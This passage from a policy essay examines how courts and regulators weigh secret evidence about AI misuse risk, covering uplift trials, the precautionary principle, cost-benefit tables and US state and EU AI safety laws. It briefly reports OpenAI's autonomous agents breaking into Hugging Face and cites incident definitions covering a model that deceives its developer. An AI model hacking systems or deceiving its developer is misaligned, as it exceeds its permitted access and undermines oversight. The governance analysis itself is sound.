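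Suppose a developer reveals that 18 of 30 novices completed a harmless laboratory task with the model, compared with 9 of 30 without it. Its head of biosecurity testifies that the task closely resembles a step in making a weapon, but refuses to describe the task or the step. Under *Joiner*, the judge would probably exclude that opinion, because the link between the task and a weapon rests on the witness's word. The figures might still be admitted to show what the company knew when it made its decision.

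A sensible judge would offer a protective order before excluding any evidence. The drug company could nominate an independent virologist, who would read the protocol at the developer's office and take no copies. Suppose she finds that six of the 18 successful novices had worked in a laboratory before, and that nobody in the other group had. Without those six, 12 of 24 novices succeeded (50%), against 9 of 30 in the other group (30%). In a trial this small, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. She could explain this in open court without naming the organism or the step.

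The developer might still win. If its staff had not noticed the mistake, they could reasonably have believed the original figures, and even the weaker result might justify caution. If they knew about the six and said nothing, their belief looks much less reasonable.

If the developer refuses to let anyone see the protocol, the judge can order it to do so and penalise continued refusal, for instance by treating the disputed point as proved against it, as the trial judge did in *Reynolds*. A private company cannot claim the state secrets privilege to prevent this. A company whose protocol really was dangerous would then have to choose between showing it to one vetted expert and losing $30 million, and most would probably settle.

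The result could be very different if a government institute had run the test in a classified setting. The government could then claim the privilege, which would remove the test from the case. If the developer could not fairly defend itself without the test, an American court might dismiss the suit. The drug company would then lose because of evidence that its expert, and perhaps the judge, had not read. An English judge could instead hold a closed hearing, with a special advocate for the drug company, but only if disclosure would damage national security. Harm to the developer's business would not be enough.

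The same questions arise when a secret test is reassuring. If a victim of an attack sued the developer, and the developer cited an unpublished trial in which its model gave novices no help, the victim's expert should have the same access to that trial, including records of how testers elicited the model's capabilities.

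## Weighing withheld evidence in regulation

A regulator can act on weaker evidence than a court would want. A court usually decides liability for something that has already happened, while a regulator often has to decide whether to restrict a product before anyone has been hurt, and can revise its decision later. The regulator still needs some evidence, though, and with AI misuse the only strong evidence may be a finding that nobody but the regulator and the developer has seen.

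### The evidential trigger

The evidential trigger is the amount of evidence of possible serious harm that a regulator needs before it may take precautions. EU law has one of the most developed versions. Under the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000), authorities may act while the science is incomplete or uncertain if there are already signs of a danger greater than the EU is willing to accept. Their measures should be proportionate, take account of costs and benefits, and remain open to review as the science improves.

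Authorities can also decide who has to produce the missing evidence. EUR-Lex's official summary, *The precautionary principle*, explains that people who object to a product normally have to show that it is dangerous. Authorities acting as a precaution may instead require the manufacturer to show that it is safe, but they have to decide this case by case. The European Commission presented its guidelines on the principle partly as a guard against governments using precaution as an excuse to keep out foreign goods.

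The leading judgment concerns virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster. The EU banned this use in 1998 because officials feared that bacteria in livestock would become resistant and pass that resistance to bacteria in people, which could make related hospital drugs useless. The EU's own scientific committee had found no immediate risk. Pfizer, the manufacturer, sued, and on 11 September 2002 the Court of First Instance (now the General Court) rejected all its claims, according to the United Nations Environment Programme.

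*Precautionary Principle*, a review of that court's case law, quotes the limits it set. Authorities do not need "conclusive scientific evidence of the reality of the risk", but they cannot rely on "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk, founded on mere conjecture". They must first assess how likely and how serious the harm would be. The court also let the EU depart from its committee's advice, provided the EU gave reasons of comparable scientific quality.

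By this standard, a developer's statement that it "could not rule out" danger is not enough, since a company could say that without running any tests. The planning trials do meet the standard, because they found a specific effect that could plausibly lead to harm. So does the AI Security Institute's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra could take over an unguarded network. For several of the best-known risks, a regulator can therefore meet the standard using only public evidence. Secret evidence matters more when the regulator decides how severe its measures should be.

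### Evidence that only the regulator has seen

The evidence for some risks may still be entirely secret. One argument for letting regulators act on it is that medicines agencies have long approved drugs using files that patients never read. The *Pfizer* test also concerns the quality of the evidence, not how many people have read it. If secret evidence could not count, regulators would have to ignore findings that were too hazardous to publish.

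Opponents can point to the same judgment, where the court wanted scientific advice to rest on excellence, independence and transparency. A result is hard to call scientifically verified if nobody outside the company has checked it. Pfizer could read the studies used against its product and hire scientists to attack them. Officials can also more easily overstate evidence they know nobody will see, or use it to favour one company over another.

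Whether it is fair to rely on secret evidence depends largely on whom the measure binds. If a regulator orders a developer to add filters because of the developer's own secret test, the company knows the evidence and can contest it. If the regulator instead uses that test to stop a smaller rival from publishing its model's weights, the rival is in much the same position as Yassin Kadi, who had to answer accusations without seeing the evidence for them. Before imposing such a rule, the regulator should at least have to show the evidence to an expert whom the rival accepts.

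### The EPA's rule on non-public data

The United States briefly adopted a rule against relying on data that outsiders cannot check. In April 2018 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed that major regulations not rely on studies of how dose relates to harm unless the underlying data were public. Supporters argued that anyone who must obey an expensive rule should be able to check the science behind it.

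Critics replied that the rule would exclude much of the best evidence on air pollution. Harvard's Six Cities study, for example, followed about 8,100 adults for 14 to 16 years and found a death rate 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the cleanest. The researchers had promised participants confidentiality, so they could not simply publish the records.

The final rule, published on 6 January 2021, was milder. The EPA would give "greater consideration" to studies whose data outsiders could get and validate, and its head could grant exemptions. The agency put the rule into force immediately, saying it concerned only internal procedure. A federal judge in Montana rejected that argument on 27 January and, with the new administration's agreement, struck the rule down on 1 February. The courts therefore never decided whether a regulator may discount a study because the public cannot see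 its data. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to publish the data behind influential scientific findings, with exceptions for national security and confidential business information.

Applied to AI misuse, the 2018 proposal would have the perverse effect of restricting regulators most when the findings were most dangerous. A regulator could use a multiple-choice score that anyone can check, but not a laboratory trial whose records would help someone make a virus.

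The Six Cities study also suggests a better rule for regulators, which is to discount a misuse finding only until somebody independent has examined the data. Harvard eventually let an independent team reanalyse the confidential records. The Health Effects Institute, which the EPA and the motor industry fund jointly, organised the work. In 2000 the team reported an increase in deaths of 28%, very close to the original figure. Readers who had doubted Harvard's researchers now had good reason to believe them, although the records were still secret. If developers and the officials who want to regulate them jointly funded a similar review of misuse evidence, neither could easily dismiss the result.

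### Weighing harm against the cost of acting

Evidence that reaches the trigger allows a regulator to act but does not tell it what to do. A simple rule is to act when

p × H > C

where p is the probability that the danger is real, H is the harm that the measure would prevent if it is, and C is what the measure costs.

Take the earlier example of a developer that reports, from secret tests, that its new model could help a trained biologist make a weapon. A regulator thinks that, if the report is true, an unrestricted release would cause $2 billion of harm on average, which might mean a small chance of a very large attack. It has two possible measures:

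- Filters and identity checks would cost $100 million and prevent half the harm. They are worth it if p × $1 billion exceeds $100 million, so p must be above 10%.
- Blocking the model for good would cost $700 million in lost sales and research, and prevent all the harm. Compared with the filters, it prevents another $1 billion of harm for another $600 million, so p must be above 60%.

The next table adds the cost of each measure to the harm still expected with that measure in place, using the probabilities from the earlier example.

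| Regulator's estimate of p | No action | Filters | Block the model | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (a sceptic, before any report) | $100m | $150m | $700m | No action |
| 16% (the sceptic, after the developer's report) | $320m | $260m | $700m | Filters |
| 47% (someone who began at 20%, after the report) | $940m | $570m | $700m | Filters |
| 78% (the same person, after an independent test) | $1,560m | $880m | $700m | Block |

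The developer's unverifiable report is enough for the sceptic to require filters, but not for the person who began at 20% to block the model. At a false-report rate of one in five, the report alone cannot raise that person's estimate above 56%.

This regulator should be willing to pay up to about $85 million for an independent test, far more than a typical evaluation is likely to cost. Suppose it requires filters and then commissions the test from the earlier example, which would be right 80% of the time. If the test confirms the finding, the regulator blocks the model. If not, the regulator lowers its estimate to about 18% and keeps the filters. Averaged over both outcomes, the expected cost falls from about $567 million to $481 million.

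How easily a precaution can be reversed matters as well as its cost. If the finding turns out to be false, a regulator can lift the requirement for filters within days, but a company whose model was blocked may have already disbanded the team that built it. Temporary measures tend to become permanent when nobody has to justify them again, so a precaution based on secret evidence should expire unless the regulator renews it.

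Withheld evidence that a model is safe calls for the same care as withheld evidence that it is dangerous. A developer might cite an unpublished trial as a reason to drop its model's filters or to publish the model's weights. If the trial was wrong, the regulator can restore the filters later, but nobody can take back the weights, so the regulator should want an independent test before they are published.

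One objection to the rule is that a large enough H justifies any measure. If the harm in the example were $2 trillion, filters would be worthwhile at a probability of 0.01% and blocking the model at 0.06%. Judge Warren's ruling against *The Progressive* had the same weakness. The evidential trigger prevents the worst abuses, because a regulator cannot apply the rule until it has something better than conjecture. Beyond that point, the rule does favour acting on small probabilities of enormous harm, and people who dislike the result have to dispute the estimates. They should check that C includes everything the measure would destroy, such as medicines that researchers would have found with the model.

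### What regulators receive and the public does not

A regulator can estimate p more easily if it can see evidence that the public cannot. Since 2025, several laws have begun to give regulators this access.

| Law | In force | What the regulator receives | What the public receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Reports of serious incidents and regular summaries of risk from internal use | Safety frameworks and model reports, with redactions |
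| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Much the same, with a shorter deadline for incidents | Much the same |
| Illinois's SB 315 | 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 | A redacted report from an outside auditor | A summary and the redacted report |
| The EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 | Model reports without redactions | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce the risk |

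#### California

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places its main duties on companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Before releasing a model, these companies must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It excludes risks from information that people can already get in much the same form elsewhere, so a regulator has to compare the model with the internet, as uplift trials do.

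The company may redact what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years. If companies state which reason applies to which passage, this requirement could end the common confusion between information hazards and commercial secrets. But the company itself decides what to redact, and the law appoints no one to check those decisions.

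Companies must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours to an appropriate authority if lives are in immediate danger. Neither kind of report is open to public records requests. Martinez (2025) argues that companies' right to redact covers only published documents, which would mean they cannot redact trade secrets from reports to the state. But companies write the summaries themselves and can leave out a great deal.

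Employees who assess these risks can report redacted information to the Attorney General or a federal authority if they reasonably believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public. The company cannot use a contract to stop them.

A company also may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A claim of "below the threshold" would be a borderline case if the company's private estimate were only just below it. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it.

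The first serious test of California's AI safety law exposed a gap. When OpenAI's autonomous agents broke into Hugging Face, the state said the attack did not meet the threshold for a report, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Most of the law's definitions of a critical incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The other covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that greatly raises the risk of catastrophic harm. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, had wanted a broader definition.

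The Attorney General still investigated. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) reports that his office formally demanded information from OpenAI in late September. He sued on 15 November. The announcement, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The case may reveal more about OpenAI's internal testing than the company's routine filings have, because the state can demand documents and a court can order OpenAI to hand them over.

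*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report on California's SB 53 written by a group of experts for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, defends the law's general approach. Its contributors describe an evidence dilemma: rules made too early may lock in bad policy, while rules made too late may leave people unprotected. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. The contributors think California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models. Some of them disclose that they have since taken jobs at Anthropic, at OpenAI or in the state office that receives the companies' reports.

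#### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers bring it closer to California's law, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has the same rules as California's law on redaction and the five-year retention of records. Companies must report incidents within 72 hours, and penalties rise to $3 million for repeated violations. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive the reports, and the department can make further rules, which could require more detail about misuse tests.

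Illinois's law, signed in July 2026, is the first in any state to require an annual audit by an outside firm (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The first audits are due in 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). But the company redacts the auditor's report before sending it to the Attorney General and the state's emergency agency (DLA Piper, 2026). An Illinois official could therefore read an independent report on a developer without learning the facts that most worried the auditor.

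#### The European Union

The EU's regulator is entitled to see the most withheld evidence. Companies that make the most capable general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce serious risks since 2 August 2025. Many of them signed a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply, but Meta refused.

Companies that follow the Code's safety chapter send the EU's AI Office a report on each new model by the time they release it. They may redact only what national security law requires them to. The report must explain why the company considers the risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would make that reasoning no longer hold, which is very close to what Stein-Perlman found missing from public reports. It must also include random samples of the model's answers on the relevant tests.

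The public gets much less, because a company publishes a summary only where necessary to assess or reduce the risk, and may remove sensitive commercial information from it. The AI Act also requires officials to protect the trade secrets and security information they obtain. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies for breaking these rules, demand documents and test the models itself. Europeans must therefore rely on the AI Office much as the public relies on METR, but the office does not routinely publish what it examined or whether it was satisfied.

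### The glyphosate rulings

People can sometimes force a regulator to release unpublished evidence. Glyphosate is the active ingredient in Roundup and many other weedkillers. In 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified it as probably carcinogenic. Later that year the European Food Safety Authority concluded that it was unlikely to cause cancer in people, relying partly on studies that the manufacturers had never published.

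Anthony Tweedale asked EFSA for two toxicity studies that had helped to set the safe daily intake. Four Green members of the European Parliament asked for parts of the unpublished cancer studies. EFSA refused both requests, saying that disclosure would harm the companies' commercial interests. On 7 March 2019 the General Court annulled both refusals.

The result depended on a rule that lawmakers had made in advance. Under EU environmental law, the public interest in disclosure automatically outweighs commercial interests when the information relates to emissions into the environment. Farmers release glyphosate on purpose, so the court applied the rule. It held that the public was entitled to know what is emitted and how it affects the environment.

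A request for an AI company's full model report would probably fail, because test results are not emissions and the automatic rule does not override the separate exception for public security. Lawmakers could still borrow the approach. They could bar companies from citing trade secrecy to hide the sample size, comparison group or overall result of a test for mass harm, while letting them withhold hazardous methods on security grounds.

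The EU had already begun to change its law before the rulings. Since March 2021 EFSA has published most of the studies that companies submit with their applications. Companies must also notify EFSA when they commission a study to support an application, so that they cannot conceal unfavourable ones. The notification requirement would suit misuse evidence especially well. A register listing only the title and date of each test would give an attacker almost no information. Regulators could use it to identify unreported tests, much as researchers used a complete list of antidepressant trials to find out how many had gone unpublished. California's and New York's laws do not require such a register.

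### Proposals for compulsory outside evaluation

Companies set the terms of access for evaluators such as METR and can withdraw that access. The EU's Code already calls for signatories to use independent evaluators for their riskiest models, with exceptions, such as when a company cannot find a qualified one. Lawmakers in Massachusetts have proposed going further.

In July 2026 the state Senate passed an economic development bill that would require independent reviews of the largest developers' models at least every 120 days. Massachusetts Legislature's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), a floor amendment, sets out detailed terms:

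- Evaluators would see the unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the law, and could test its most capable models.
- They could ask relevant questions, and the company would have to give reasonable answers.
- They would publish their own report and say whether they disagree with the company's.
- They would judge whether the company's redactions were appropriate and whether they mattered.

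The last of these is the most useful to someone who cannot see the evidence, since no American state yet requires an independent person to say whether a redaction was justified. The amendment would also raise the standard for the company's own risk report, which would have to give enough evidence and reasoning for a reasonable person to reach a similar conclusion about the risk.

Some familiar weaknesses remain. The company would choose its evaluator and could pay it market rates, although the fee could not depend on the result. It could also restrict note-taking and make evaluators work on its premises, which is reasonable when the evidence is a virus protocol but would make a long technical review harder. The Attorney General could publish ratings of evaluators based partly on their record of finding real problems, which would give the public some of the track-record information it now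 lacks.

Ryan (2026) reports in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* that Anthropic supports the proposal, while OpenAI prefers the Illinois model and warns that frequent reviews would delay the release of cybersecurity tools that defenders need. The amendment weakens this objection because it does not make release wait for an evaluation, and Ryan reports that the state could not use the findings to halt development. Reviews would still take up the time of staff who know the models best.

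The proposal may not become law. Mendelsohn (2026) reports in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* that the House version has no AI provisions, that the two chambers have been negotiating since 30 July, and that the bill will fail if they do not agree by 5 January 2027.

Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill from Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte. It would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and submit to independent audits, according to *What They're Saying* from Trahan's office. It would also set a single national standard, according to Capitol Releases. That could displace stricter state laws, and SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law overrides it.

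Dario Amodei's outline of November 2026, described earlier, would give the government much more power than any of these, including the power to block a model on evidence that the public never sees. By the arithmetic above, blocking a model is the measure that most needs an independent test of the evidence, which the outline's audits and embedded evaluators might provide. The proposed wait of 60 to 90 days is easier to justify on uncertain evidence, because it does limited harm and gives evaluators time to check the company's findings.

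A law that lets the government block a model based on secret evidence should also require the government to publish who examined the evidence, whether they agreed, and what kinds of material it redacted.
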